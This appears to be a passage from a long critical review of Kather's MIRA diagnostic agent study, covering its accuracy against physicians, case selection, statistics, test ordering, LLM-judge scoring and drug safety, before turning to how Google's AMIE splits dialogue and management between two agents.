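A referee asked Kather's team to survey the ten doctors who had questioned the patient agent, for example by asking them to score the realism of the dialogue from one to ten. The team declined because the doctors' memories would be unreliable by then, and argued that the doctors' success in completing the cases was "strong implicit validation". That success is a poor substitute for a survey, since people can also complete an unrealistic exercise.

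The referee who raised the "perfect historian" objection eventually accepted that the team had done what it could in a simulation, and that only a trial with real patients could remove the problem. Kather agreed that such a trial would be the definitive test. Until then, he hopes other researchers will use the published code to make the simulated patients hesitate, leave things out and contradict themselves.

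## Diagnostic accuracy of MIRA and ten physicians

MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 patients correctly, according to The Decoder. Ten doctors, split into two groups, worked through 311 of the same cases. On those 311, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a group of four board-certified specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists.

What these numbers mean depends on which patients and doctors Kather's team picked, and on what it accepted as the right answer.

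### How the team chose the cases

The team first searched MIMIC-IV automatically for patients with diagnosis codes for eight diseases, considering both the emergency department diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis. According to the peer-review file of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, neither was reliable enough alone. Discharge codes can reflect billing priorities, and emergency diagnoses are sometimes wrong because results are still pending.

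Physicians then reviewed 600 cases by hand. They knew the recorded diagnosis and asked whether a clinician could have reached it with only the information from the first day. The team took minimum requirements for each disease from guidelines and journal articles. For example, a pneumonia case needed a chest image, and a pancreatitis case needed a blood test for lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed. Two physicians agreed to remove 26 cases that lacked such evidence.

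| Disease | Reviewed | Removed | Kept | Also given to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 149 | 1 | 148 | 43 |
| Cholecystitis | 144 | 15 | 129 | 45 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 90 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 0 | 54 | 44 |
| Pancreatitis | 53 | 1 | 52 | 42 |
| Urinary tract infection | 52 | 3 | 49 | 45 |
| Pneumonia | 35 | 6 | 29 | 26 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 0 | 23 | 21 |
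| All | 600 | 26 | 574 | 311 |

Some of the pneumonia patients, for instance, had come from another hospital with a chest X-ray on a disc. The doctors in Boston could look at it, but MIMIC-IV contains only tests from the Boston hospital, so neither MIRA nor the doctors in the study could have seen the image.

One referee was concerned that this filtering could have introduced selection bias and asked the team to try MIRA on some of the excluded cases. Another, a surgeon, objected that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, which are common in real medicine. Kather replied that the team had removed records with technical gaps and kept patients with vague complaints. He also pointed out that the task was open-ended, since neither MIRA nor the doctors had a list of the eight diseases to choose from. The team added a flow chart of the selection but did not run MIRA on the excluded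 cases, arguing that nobody could fairly score a diagnosis when essential evidence was missing.

This is a good answer, at least for the 26 cases. Even if MIRA had failed on all of them, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 85%.

The rule about first-day evidence matters more. It excluded patients who were admitted with a completely different working diagnosis or whose disease showed itself only later in the stay. The team seems to have applied it mostly before drawing the 600 cases, so the count of 26 doesn't reflect it. The rule makes sense because MIRA and the doctors saw only early results. But patients whose own doctors first mistook their illness for something else most need a better diagnosis, and MIRA would probably do worse on them. The 88.9% therefore applies to patients whose disease a doctor could recognise on the first day.

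Another referee complained that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates. Kather answered that the cases included all the patients' other illnesses, and that some patients took more than 30 medicines. The cases were therefore more complex than the eight labels suggest, but no patient had a main diagnosis outside the eight or turned out to have nothing serious.

The study's mix of diseases also differs from an ordinary emergency department's. To defend his choice of diseases, Kather cited American figures for 2022, when urinary tract infections and pneumonia accounted for about 2.9 million emergency visits and gallstone disease for about half a million. Yet the study has only 78 cases of the two infections and 129 of cholecystitis, which gallstones usually cause. Many patients with infections go home the same day, and the study includes only those who stayed. MIRA did worst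 on these two infections, so its average accuracy would probably be lower in a department that sees more of them.

### The residents and the specialists

The first version of the paper compared MIRA with six doctors (four residents and two specialists). Its abstract described MIRA as "significantly outperforming six human physicians". The referees thought the group was too small and too junior to support this claim, and one asked for board-certified emergency physicians.

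Kather explained that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine. Residents in their first few years of specialty training do most of the front-line work, and specialists in fields such as internal medicine, surgery or anaesthesiology supervise them or are on call. He argued that this made the mixed group typical of a German emergency department. The team still recruited four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years' experience, including emergency work, and repeated the whole comparison with them. These four did not know which diseases were in the study.

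Both groups are useful benchmarks, because the mixed group is closer to the doctors a patient might meet in a German hospital and the specialists are a harder test. But the patients came from Boston, and emergency medicine is a separate specialty in the United States. The study included no doctors certified in emergency medicine, so it didn't compare MIRA with the kind of doctor who would normally see these patients.

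The surgeon also argued that the task suited an AI agent better than a person. Kather replied that hospital doctors already spend much of their time in such software, and that the AI and the doctors had the same options, though only the doctors lost the visual cues they normally rely on.

Within each group, only one doctor saw each patient. Kather's team reasoned that several doctors don't normally diagnose the same emergency patient independently, and that pooling their answers would be unrealistic. If each group divided the cases evenly, each specialist saw about 78 patients and each doctor in the mixed group about 52.

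This design gives the study many patients but few doctors, so one specialist's poor performance could explain part of MIRA's lead, though probably not all of it. One of the four specialists could easily have fallen ten cases behind the others because they were tired or disliked the software, and that alone would account for a third of the lead. To explain the whole lead if the other three had been as accurate as MIRA, the fourth would have had to diagnose only about half of their patients correctly, which is unlikely for an experienced specialist.

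In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models for patient*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists, the health informatics researcher Julie Jacko similarly said that the small number of physicians limits how firmly anyone can interpret the differences in performance. The mixed group eases this limitation a little, because it consisted of six other doctors and also scored lower than MIRA.

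### Comparing the same 311 patients

The percentages correspond to about 273 correct diagnoses for MIRA, 243 for the specialists and 221 for the mixed group. MIRA therefore correctly diagnosed about 30 more patients than the specialists did.

Kather's team used McNemar's test for paired data to check whether a lead this large could be due to chance. The test first sorts the patients into four groups.

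| | Specialists right | Specialists wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

Only the 66 patients on whom the two sides differed count. The test treats each of them as a coin toss and asks how often 66 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 48 to 18:

p = 2 × [C(66,0) + C(66,1) + … + C(66,18)] / 2^66 ≈ 0.0003

C(66,k) is the number of ways the specialists could do better on exactly k of the 66 patients. The sum covers k from 0 to 18, and doubling it includes equally lopsided results in the specialists' favour.

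The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* also gives the ratio of 48 to 18, about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.9), because a small p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. A standard calculation from the same counts gives MIRA a lead of about 5 to 15 percentage points. So MIRA's advantage over these four specialists is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

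In the comparison with the mixed group of doctors, MIRA alone was right in 64 cases and the doctors alone in 14. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. These counts put MIRA ahead by 50 patients, while the percentages imply about 52, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The coin-toss calculation treats every patient's result as independent. Each specialist diagnosed dozens of patients, so the results aren't fully independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate. The intervals describe how MIRA would compare with the same four specialists on more patients like these. Four other specialists might have done better or worse.

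The specialists got about 22 more patients right than the mixed group, so experience seems to have helped. The Decoder and Topol correctly attribute the 78.1% figure to the four specialists, but Nature Asia attributes it to six physicians, which makes the mixed group look better than it was.

### Results by disease

MIRA correctly diagnosed all 43 of the shared appendicitis patients, compared with 88% for the specialists, according to Topol. Of 42 pancreatitis patients, MIRA correctly diagnosed 40 (95.2%) and the specialists 33 (78.6%).

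Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as these two. He added that MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap between them was also smallest. If so, MIRA would have little advantage in diagnosing two of the most common reasons for an emergency visit.

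The paired results in the supplement can be used to check this. The table below lists the diseases in order of MIRA's lead over the specialists.

| Disease | Shared cases | Only MIRA right | Only specialists right | Lead over specialists (points) | Lead over mixed group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 23 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 33 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
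| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

MIRA's lead over the specialists was largest in pneumonia and third largest in urinary tract infections. It was smallest in pancreatic cancer and blood clots in the lung. Some pancreatic cancer patients' files already contained the diagnosis. These results contradict Xing's description of the gap.

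He also overstates how much appendicitis and pancreatitis contributed to MIRA's 30-patient lead. Together they account for 12 of those patients, and pneumonia and urinary tract infections account for another 12. The other four diseases make up half of the shared cases but account for only six.

It also isn't obvious why a clear test result should favour MIRA. If a scan report shows a clot in the lung, a doctor can read it as easily as an LLM can, and both should get the diagnosis right. The results for lung clots fit this. In appendicitis and pancreatitis, the specialists must have missed useful information, not requested it, or drawn a different conclusion from it, but the published counts don't show which.

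Xing is right that MIRA did worst on the two infections. The Decoder reports accuracy of 72.4% for pneumonia and 77.6% for urinary tract infections, compared with 98.6% for appendicitis and 92.3% for pancreatitis. These percentages match whole numbers of patients in the full set of 574, such as 21 of 29 for pneumonia. The two infections therefore accounted for 19 of MIRA's roughly 64 errors, but only 14% of the cases.

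This is enough to estimate the specialists' scores. MIRA got eight of the 29 pneumonia patients wrong, and 26 of the 29 were in the shared set. If the team used the same MIRA runs in both analyses, MIRA was right on 18 to 21 of those 26. The specialists were right on five fewer, or 13 to 16 patients (50% to 62%). The same reasoning gives them 60% to 69% for urinary tract infections. Both ranges are well below the specialists' average of 78.1%, as Xing said.

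His broader point that the clear-cut diseases were different also has some merit. In appendicitis and pancreatitis, the specialists diagnosed only one patient whom MIRA missed. In the two infections, they diagnosed seven whom MIRA missed, while MIRA diagnosed 19 whom they missed. MIRA still did better than the specialists in the infections, but a doctor's second opinion would have corrected more of its mistakes there.

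All of these comparisons involve small numbers. After correction for testing eight diseases, MIRA's lead over the specialists was not statistically significant for any single disease. In pneumonia, a split of 8 to 3 would occur by chance in about one in every four or five studies. Against the mixed group, only the lead in pancreatitis was significant after correction. The data contradict the claim that the gap was smallest in the infections, but they can't establish that it is truly largest there.

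Another explanation for MIRA's lead, according to Xing, is that it ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether it did better because of its reasoning or because it had more information.

### Who decided what was correct

MIRA and the doctors wrote their diagnoses in their own words, which could differ from those in the record, for example "inflamed gallbladder with stones" instead of "acute cholecystitis". The team used an LLM judge based on GPT-4o, which also underlies MIRA, to decide whether the diagnoses matched. A referee warned that such a judge might favour answers phrased in its own style.

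Kather replied that a board-certified physician had checked the LLM judge's decisions. The physician agreed with nearly all of them and found that the judge's mistakes did not systematically favour MIRA or the doctors. This is fairly reassuring for a task as simple as matching disease names, but judging whether a treatment plan is good leaves much more room for bias.

The recorded diagnosis could also be wrong. The same referee pointed out that the hospital had made it using later results, and suggested that a panel of independent emergency physicians diagnose some of the patients using only the early data. The team instead asked one board-certified physician with emergency experience to assess 90 of the shared cases. This physician had the complete data from the start of each patient's stay and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90 cases.

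Even with perfect agreement in 90 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%, or around 12 of the 311 patients. Such errors would lower the score of anyone who found the real disease. They could give MIRA a lead only if it tended to repeat the Boston doctors' mistakes and the specialists did not, so faulty records are unlikely to explain a lead of 30.

The check is less independent than it looks, however. The cases had already passed a review in which physicians confirmed that the first day's data supported the recorded diagnosis, so a second physician looking at similar data would probably agree. Kather also did not make clear in the reply whether this physician knew the recorded diagnosis beforehand.

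Still, a doctor with MIRA's accuracy of 87.8% would get 90 patients in a row right less than once in 100,000 attempts. If the physician did work without knowing the answers, the difference from the main results must come mostly from having all the data at hand. The four specialists had to ask for each piece of information, and many of their errors may have come from not requesting something, more than from misreading what they had. Hager and colleagues found a similar drop among LLMs when the models had to gather the data themselves. This explanation would also fit Xing's suggestion that MIRA did better because it ordered more tests.

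### Could GPT-4o have seen the records before?

The Boston records date from 2008 to 2019, and thousands of researchers have been able to apply for access to them. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trained GPT-4o on. If the training text included these patients, MIRA may have memorized some of the answers.

A referee asked the team to acknowledge this, and it did. Kather considers it unlikely because access to the database is restricted, but he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out. The paper now warns that its accuracy figures may be an upper bound.

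Midhun Parakkal Unni, an AI researcher also at Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that GPT-4o may have been trained on published papers that used the database, even if it was never trained on the records themselves. He thought this might not matter much in practice, since many real cases resemble earlier ones. Papers mostly report averages and patterns, so a model would learn more from them about what usually happens at this hospital than about any particular patient.

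Memorised records would be a more serious problem than the simulated patients' unusually clear histories, because they could help only MIRA, as the doctors had never seen these patients. But MIRA started each case with only the main complaint and would have had to recognise the patient from fragments of conversation and laboratory values. It also got more than a quarter of the pneumonia cases wrong, which suggests that it had not memorised most of the answers, though memory may still have helped it to some extent.

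Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre called such contamination "a typical and serious problem" and said that other researchers need to use the systems before anyone can be certain of the results. They can do so with MIRA because its code is public. The most direct test would use patients treated after OpenAI had finished training the model, in a hospital whose records have never been available for research.

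Such a test would also address the study's reliance on patients from one hospital. The surgeon who reviewed the paper noted that the hospital is a large academic centre and that few American hospitals perform so many Whipple procedures, a major operation for pancreatic cancer. Kather answered that pancreatic cancer made up only 4% of the cases and that the other diseases are common everywhere. But the patients with common diseases also came from this hospital, as did the notes and scan reports that MIRA read. A hospital with shorter notes or fewer scans would give MIRA less information.

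Another referee suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, especially from outside MIMIC-IV, and having the LLM judge score them so that no doctor had to. The team declined, saying that its 574 cases already exceeded the 159 in the first AMIE study and the 80 that Hager and colleagues had used to compare LLMs with doctors, and that it was planning further work on other patients. The referee accepted this as reasonable. However, the reply defended the number of cases, and the referee had also asked for different hospitals and for data that GPT-4o could not have seen. A few hundred recent cases from a second hospital would have been more informative than thousands more from Boston.

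## MIRA's tests, treatments and safety checks

MIRA requested more blood tests than the doctors did, which may help explain why it diagnosed more patients correctly. Kather's team took the blood values that the Boston hospital measured in each patient's first 24 hours and counted how many each side requested. MIRA requested 51.1%, the board-certified specialists 28.3% and the mixed cohort 34.6%, according to the *Peer Review File*. In the median case, the specialists requested seven fewer of these values than MIRA did.

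The lack of one-click panels and MIRA's instructions to request a comprehensive list probably widened this gap. Kather compares the difference to ordering a slightly broader standard panel.

### Extra tests and missed tests

These percentages leave out tests that MIRA or the doctors requested but the hospital didn't perform. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* counts both kinds of deviation for the 311 shared patients. The table shows the number of patients for whom each side had the lower rate, and the rest were ties.

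| Type of test | MIRA missed less | Specialists missed less | MIRA had fewer extras | Specialists had fewer extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood values | 275 | 29 | 106 | 186 |
| Scans | 22 | 45 | 130 | 22 |
| Microbiology | 26 | 35 | 48 | 20 |

MIRA over-ordered only blood tests. Compared with the specialists, it requested fewer scans that were absent from the hospital record, but it also missed more of the scans that the hospital had done. Much of this gap came from patients with pancreatitis. The specialists requested more of the recorded scans than MIRA did for ten of these patients, and MIRA did not request more than they did for any. This may not matter much, because typical pain and a high lipase level can be enough to diagnose pancreatitis without a scan, and MIRA diagnosed nearly all of these patients correctly.

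Neither MIRA nor the specialists did well in microbiology. MIRA requested none of the recorded tests for more than half of the patients, and the same was true of the specialists.

### Did the extra blood tests buy accuracy?

One referee wrote that an agent that becomes more accurate simply by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". The referee had expected experiments to explain and improve this behaviour, but Kather's team answered mainly with arguments and further analysis of the existing results.

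The published data suggest that blood tests can't fully explain MIRA's lead in diagnosis. The mixed cohort requested more of the recorded values than the specialists but diagnosed fewer patients correctly. MIRA's diagnostic lead also wasn't consistently larger for diseases where it had a larger lead in blood testing. For lung clots, MIRA covered the recorded blood values better in 36 patients and the specialists did in eight, but MIRA's diagnostic lead was only two percentage points. For urinary tract infections, the split was closer, at 29 to 14, but MIRA's diagnostic lead was 16 points.

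These comparisons are crude, since a single decisive value such as lipase can matter more than 20 routine ones. MIRA also looked up the physical examination in 36 patients where the specialist did not, while the reverse happened in only seven. An emergency doctor is unlikely to skip examining a real patient, so the specialists probably missed some information because the software was unfamiliar.

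A more direct test would be to give MIRA only the results the specialists requested and count how many patients it still diagnosed correctly. Tu and colleagues did something similar when they gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. Kather's team reported no such experiment, so the share of MIRA's lead that comes from extra data is unknown.

Kather's argument about cost is stronger. An extra blood value costs little once someone has drawn the blood, whereas a CT scan is expensive and exposes the patient to radiation. He also points out that MIRA requested only about half of the values the hospital had measured. Even with the unrecorded values included, MIRA's total is about three-fifths of the hospital's. Some of the extra values, such as kidney function, also help a doctor choose a safe dose.

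Cheap tests can still lead to expensive ones. Laboratories usually set a normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall within it. If seven extra values were independent, a healthy person would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95^7) of at least one abnormal result. In a hospital, someone might then repeat the test or order a scan. The simulation ends at admission, so it leaves out most of these later costs.

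### The cost-watching agent in MAI-DxO

The same referee suggested borrowing an idea from MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which divides the work among several roles. Kather describes one as a steward that tracks spending and can veto tests of little value.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compared MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 model. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397. In a more expensive setting, it reached 85.5% for $7,184.

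The first comparison supports Kather's view that an AI system can be both accurate and economical, since MAI-DxO matched o3 for less than a third of the cost. The second supports the referee, because MAI-DxO gained 5.6 percentage points of accuracy at three times the cost. For every 1,000 patients, that would mean 56 more correct diagnoses for about $4.8 million extra.

MIRA has no steward, but Kather's team added one to its plans for future work. This second agent would check MIRA's test requests and suggest cheaper alternatives that still follow guidelines. It would examine requests for expensive scans more strictly than requests for a few more blood values. MAI-DxO's results show that such an agent is feasible, but not how much accuracy MIRA would lose if it had to order fewer tests.

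### How the Tversky distance penalises unneeded orders

A referee complained that the first draft scored procedures by recall, which rewards ordering everything because it doesn't penalize unneeded requests. In response, the team added precision and the Tversky distance, which combines missed and unneeded orders in one number. A distance of 0 means the orders match the hospital record exactly, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

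For procedures, the team weighted each unneeded order twice as heavily as a missed one. With weights of 2 and 1, the formula is:

distance = 1 − matched / (matched + 2 × unneeded + missed)

Suppose the hospital record lists four procedures. Dr A requests three of them and nothing else, while Dr B requests all four and one that isn't in the record.

- Dr A's distance is 1 − 3 / (3 + 0 + 1) = 0.25.
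- Dr B's distance is 1 − 4 / (4 + 2 + 0) = 0.33.

Dr B has the higher recall, but Dr A has the lower distance because unneeded orders count double, which penalises anyone who orders too much. If both kinds of error counted equally, Dr B would have the lower distance, at 0.20.

Even with this penalty, MIRA's procedure requests were closer to the hospital record than those of either cohort. Its scan requests were also closer to the record than the doctors' were. But the distance calculation assumes that the hospital's decisions were correct, so a useful procedure that the Boston doctors didn't consider counts as an error.

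### Operations and other procedures

Topol reports that MIRA correctly requested 53.5% of the procedures on record, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified specialists. The supplement's counts give slightly lower percentages, 51% and 37%, but show which diseases account for the difference between MIRA and the specialists.

| Disease | Procedures on record | MIRA matched | Specialists matched |
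|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 37 | 37 | 27 |
| Cholecystitis | 49 | 39 | 29 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 73 | 21 | 11 |
| Pancreatitis | 55 | 15 | 10 |
| Urinary tract infection | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 224 | 115 | 82 |

MIRA did best on diseases treated with one standard operation. In appendicitis, it matched every recorded procedure, with a precision of 88%. Requesting an appendectomy for all 43 appendicitis patients would have done about as well, with perfect recall and a precision of 86%, because 37 of them had a recorded procedure. Some people with appendicitis take antibiotics instead of having surgery, and these results give little sign that MIRA could identify them.

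The specialists missed ten of the appendicitis procedures, although they misdiagnosed only five of the 43 patients. So in at least five cases, a specialist recognised appendicitis but did not request a matching operation. The specialists may have meant to leave that choice to a surgeon, as emergency doctors normally do.

MIRA did much worse in pancreatic cancer and pancreatitis, where patients may need several procedures over a longer stay. Both MIRA and the specialists missed most of these procedures. In pneumonia, none of the procedures that MIRA or the specialists requested matched the record.

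### Drug treatment and guidelines

Kather's team checked drugs for the acute illness against current guidelines rather than the hospital record, because some of the recorded prescriptions date from 2008 and hospitals have their own preferences among equivalent drugs. An LLM judge compared each patient's drug list with the guideline recommendations, one class of drug at a time.

The supplement illustrates this with a case of cholecystitis. The antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam passes because the guideline recommends it, and acetaminophen passes as a painkiller. The requirement for intravenous fluid fails because nobody ordered any. An omission therefore counts against a doctor even if they would have told a nurse to start a drip instead of typing an order.

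According to Topol, MIRA followed the guidelines on intravenous fluids and painkillers more closely than the specialists did. He puts its overall improvement at 35%, but doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Odabashian, in *MIRA AI Agent in Clinical Care and Hospital Decision Making*, singles out fluids for pancreatitis, where they are central to early treatment.

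Neither commentator includes antibiotics among MIRA's advantages. When the team scored the Boston hospital's own treatment against the same guidelines, antibiotics were the weak point, while fluids and painkillers generally scored well. Kather attributes the weaker antibiotic scores partly to the age of the prescriptions, because the team compared prescriptions from as early as 2008 with guidelines from 2020 onwards. The scores measure the Boston doctors' choices, so they provide little evidence of how well MIRA chose antibiotics.

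MIRA's advantage in fluids and painkillers may come partly from its prompt, which includes instructions to cover intravenous medication, supportive measures, antibiotics and painkillers as recommended for each diagnosis. This list closely resembles the drug classes that the judge checked. The doctors had the same tools but did not work from that list, which makes the comparison a weaker test of medical judgement. Hospitals might still find the prompt useful as a reminder that helps patients get the right fluids.

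The judge also received only the diagnosis and the drug list. When a recommendation depended on other details about the patient, the judge was instructed to accept any drug the guideline mentioned as an option. A drug could therefore pass this check and still be wrong for a patient with an allergy or failing kidneys.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Besides the diagnosis judge, Kather's team used four other evaluation tools built on GPT-4o. One compared procedures, and one checked treatment against guidelines. The other two converted drug names to a standard form so that, for example, a brand name would match its generic equivalent.

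The referee who warned that GPT-4o might favour its own style pointed out that in the first draft the team had checked only the diagnosis judge against a human. The referee suggested having doctors rescore some of the other decisions or using an LLM from another company.

A board-certified physician reviewed samples from every step that used an LLM judge. The team reported very high agreement between the two, and the judge's errors did not tend to favour either MIRA or the doctors. A surgeon agreed with all the judge's decisions about whether a procedure was a direct match or only an equivalent one. Blood tests, microbiology and scans needed no LLM judge, because ordinary software could compare the requests with the record.

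These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o's preference for certain wording produced MIRA's lead, but they don't test whether the scoring rules were fair. For example, the diagnosis judge's instructions count "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (gallstones in the bile duct, perhaps with an inflamed gallbladder) as a correct diagnosis of cholecystitis. This rule rewards a hedged answer even when a doctor or an LLM applies it perfectly. The home medication results show how much a scoring rule can affect the outcome.

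### The home medication gap

In the first draft, MIRA documented 94.6% of the medicines patients took at home, while the mixed cohort documented only 5.1%. Some doctors had written "continue home medications", a common shorthand in emergency departments, and the scoring rule gave them no credit for it. This was the basis of the referee's objection about compliance with a prompt.

Kather replied that the team had asked the doctors to prescribe the individual medicines, but accepted that the shorthand was normal practice. The team then counted the shorthand as a full match, which raised recall from 5.6% to 18.1% for the mixed cohort and from 0.9% to 12.5% for the board-certified specialists. MIRA's recall in the final analysis was 95.2%.

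The shorthand explains only a small part of the gap, because in most cases the doctors neither listed the medicines nor wrote a general instruction to continue them. The specialists named 13 of the 1,376 medicines on record.

It seems very likely that the doctors could find out what the patients were taking, since they could ask the patient agent. Kather thinks they put the acute problem first. In support, he cites one study in which a thorough medication history took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency doctors spent a median of 2.2 minutes per hour on such tasks.

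The team eventually recast the exercise as a test of documentation, moved it to the supplement and said that it does not prove clinical superiority. This is fair, because the task mostly involves getting a list of medicines from the patient and entering it correctly. MIRA did this well, recording all 26 medicines for one patient and getting the name, dose, timing, frequency and route all right for 88.0% of medicines across the study. Kather suggests that MIRA could draft the list for a doctor to check, which would save time on work that doctors often postpone.

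MIRA also made duplicate drug entries. They were 4.6% of its medication entries, compared with 6.8% for the specialists and 0.7% for the mixed cohort. Kather notes that MIRA's rate is about half the 9% that a Swedish study found on printed pharmacy lists, but the mixed cohort's result shows that a much lower rate is possible.

### The review of 468 drug orders

The referees also wanted evidence that MIRA's prescriptions were safe. A board-certified physician therefore reviewed 468 of MIRA's drug orders for 56 patients, with access to their full records. The reviewer looked for six kinds of problem:

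- severe interactions between drugs
- doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function
- drugs to which the patient was allergic
- drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, prescribed without a documented reason
- unsafe use of opioids
- duplicate treatment

The reviewer found no problems of the first five kinds. Topol reports that 99.8% of the orders were correct, which is all but one.

The supplement describes three cases of duplicate treatment. In one, MIRA prescribed the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice. In another, it started two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, for a patient with a clot in the lung. Doctors often combine these at first, but MIRA did not say when to stop the enoxaparin. The third patient had diabetes and a dangerously high potassium level. MIRA listed the patient's usual insulin and correctly added a single dose of insulin with glucose to lower the potassium.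 The reviewer wanted clearer instructions to prevent a mix-up.

No severely wrong orders were found in 56 patients, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of patients receiving one extends to about 6.4%. If the true rate were 2%, roughly one in three reviews of this size would find none. Counting 468 orders instead of 56 patients gives a much lower limit, about 0.8%, but it treats each order as independent, and one patient's orders are related. For example, an agent that overlooks poor kidney function may get several of that patient's doses wrong.

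One referee called the review limited, and the team extended part of it to all 311 shared patients. The extended part covered drugs that MIRA or the doctors had started for symptoms or for problems other than the main illness. The team found no clear errors by either MIRA or the doctors, but judged a few orders unnecessary, mainly antibiotics for patients with a lung clot who also had signs of a possible infection. MIRA ordered these antibiotics for four patients, and the mixed cohort ordered them for two.

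The larger sample makes frequent severe errors in this group of drugs unlikely, but not all six checks were repeated on it. Only MIRA's orders went through the detailed review, so its error rate can't be compared with the doctors'.

Kather also offered some reassurance about radiation, reporting that MIRA did not order a second CT scan of the same body region for any of the 574 patients. But MIRA had little reason to repeat a scan in the simulation, since a second one could not have shown anything new.

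### Admission or discharge

All 574 patients in the main study had been admitted to hospital, so MIRA could not be wrong to admit them. Two referees asked how it would handle patients who could go home. The Boston database has too little information about such patients, so the team built 80 new cases from the database's records, half with pneumonia and half with a blood clot in the lung. A board-certified physician supervised the work, which included changing histories, test results and other details, and deciding which patients needed to be admitted.

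The team chose these diseases because doctors have simple scores for them. CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The simplified Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (sPESI) is a similar score for lung clots, based on age, other serious illnesses, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. MIRA's instructions mentioned neither score. MIRA had to diagnose the patient first and then decide whether to admit or discharge them.

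MIRA admitted every patient who needed a bed. Failing to admit such a patient is a more important error to avoid than an unnecessary admission, but an agent that admitted all 80 patients would also have had perfect recall. Topol notes that MIRA admitted more patients than physicians did, and attributes this to its lack of financial incentives. MIRA may also have admitted more patients because the simulation had no shortage of beds and no patients who caught an infection during an unnecessary stay.

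The sample is again small. If half of the 80 patients needed admission and MIRA missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The decisions were also relatively straightforward, because the team had picked diseases with established scores. Neither score includes whether a patient lives alone or can get back to hospital quickly, which doctors also consider before sending someone home.

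## How AMIE plans care across visits

MIRA's work ends when it admits the patient, but AMIE sees the same patient three times, so it has to remember earlier visits and change its plan when test results or side effects appear. It also has to keep up a chat with a patient who expects quick replies, but it needs more than a minute to write a treatment plan based on hundreds of pages of guidelines.

Google's team split AMIE's work between two agents, as Liévin and Palepu (2025) describe in *From diagnosis to treatment*. The Dialogue Agent talks to the patient and answers quickly from its current picture of the case. The Mx Agent (Mx is medical shorthand for management) works in the background, searching the guidelines and writing the plan. Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, calls this agent "deep-thinking". The patient hears about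 the plan only through the Dialogue Agent. In the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's team mentions an earlier sleep-coaching system with a similar split between a fast "Talker" and a slower "Reasoner".

Google trained the Dialogue Agent on medical conversations. Liévin and Palepu attribute the Mx Agent's ability to plan mainly to the extra computation it does while in use, together with a fixed reasoning structure and access to guidelines.

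### How Google trained the Dialogue Agent

Google built the first AMIE on PaLM 2, which could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The average NICE guideline in AMIE's library has about 13,000, too many for PaLM 2 to read at once. Gemini 1.5 Flash can take in two million. In the peer-review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Google's team gives this larger limit as its main reason for changing models, and adds that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most advanced model available to it for the study, which took place in November 2024.

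Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict a doctor's next message from the conversation so far. Some examples came from transcripts of real consultations. These were full of interruptions, notes such as "[laughing]" and physical examinations that make no sense in a text chat, so the team had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite them.

In one transcript, a patient with an overactive bladder mentions an earlier operation, and the doctor asks in fragments what type it was, who did it and whether it helped. In the rewritten version, the doctor introduces itself as AMIE, says that the problem sounds frustrating and asks two numbered questions. The rewriting instructions specify that the doctor should be "a lot more empathetic" and write longer messages, while patients should write short, simple ones. High empathy ratings for this version of AMIE therefore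 partly reflect a style that Google wrote into the training data.

The follow-up visits in Google's older data also lacked any record of what had happened before, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro list what the doctor in each conversation already knew about the patient. To expand the training data, the team also used the model to create fictional patients with up to three visits each. It wrote a description of each patient, then an outline of each visit and finally the full conversations, criticising and revising its own drafts. One of these patients is Javier, a child with weak, floppy muscles. At his second visit, his heart tracing is normal but two muscle enzymes are high, so the doctor suspects a neuromuscular disorder and recommends a muscle biopsy. The model's critique included praise for how the doctor explained the results and a request for more detail about the possible disorders.

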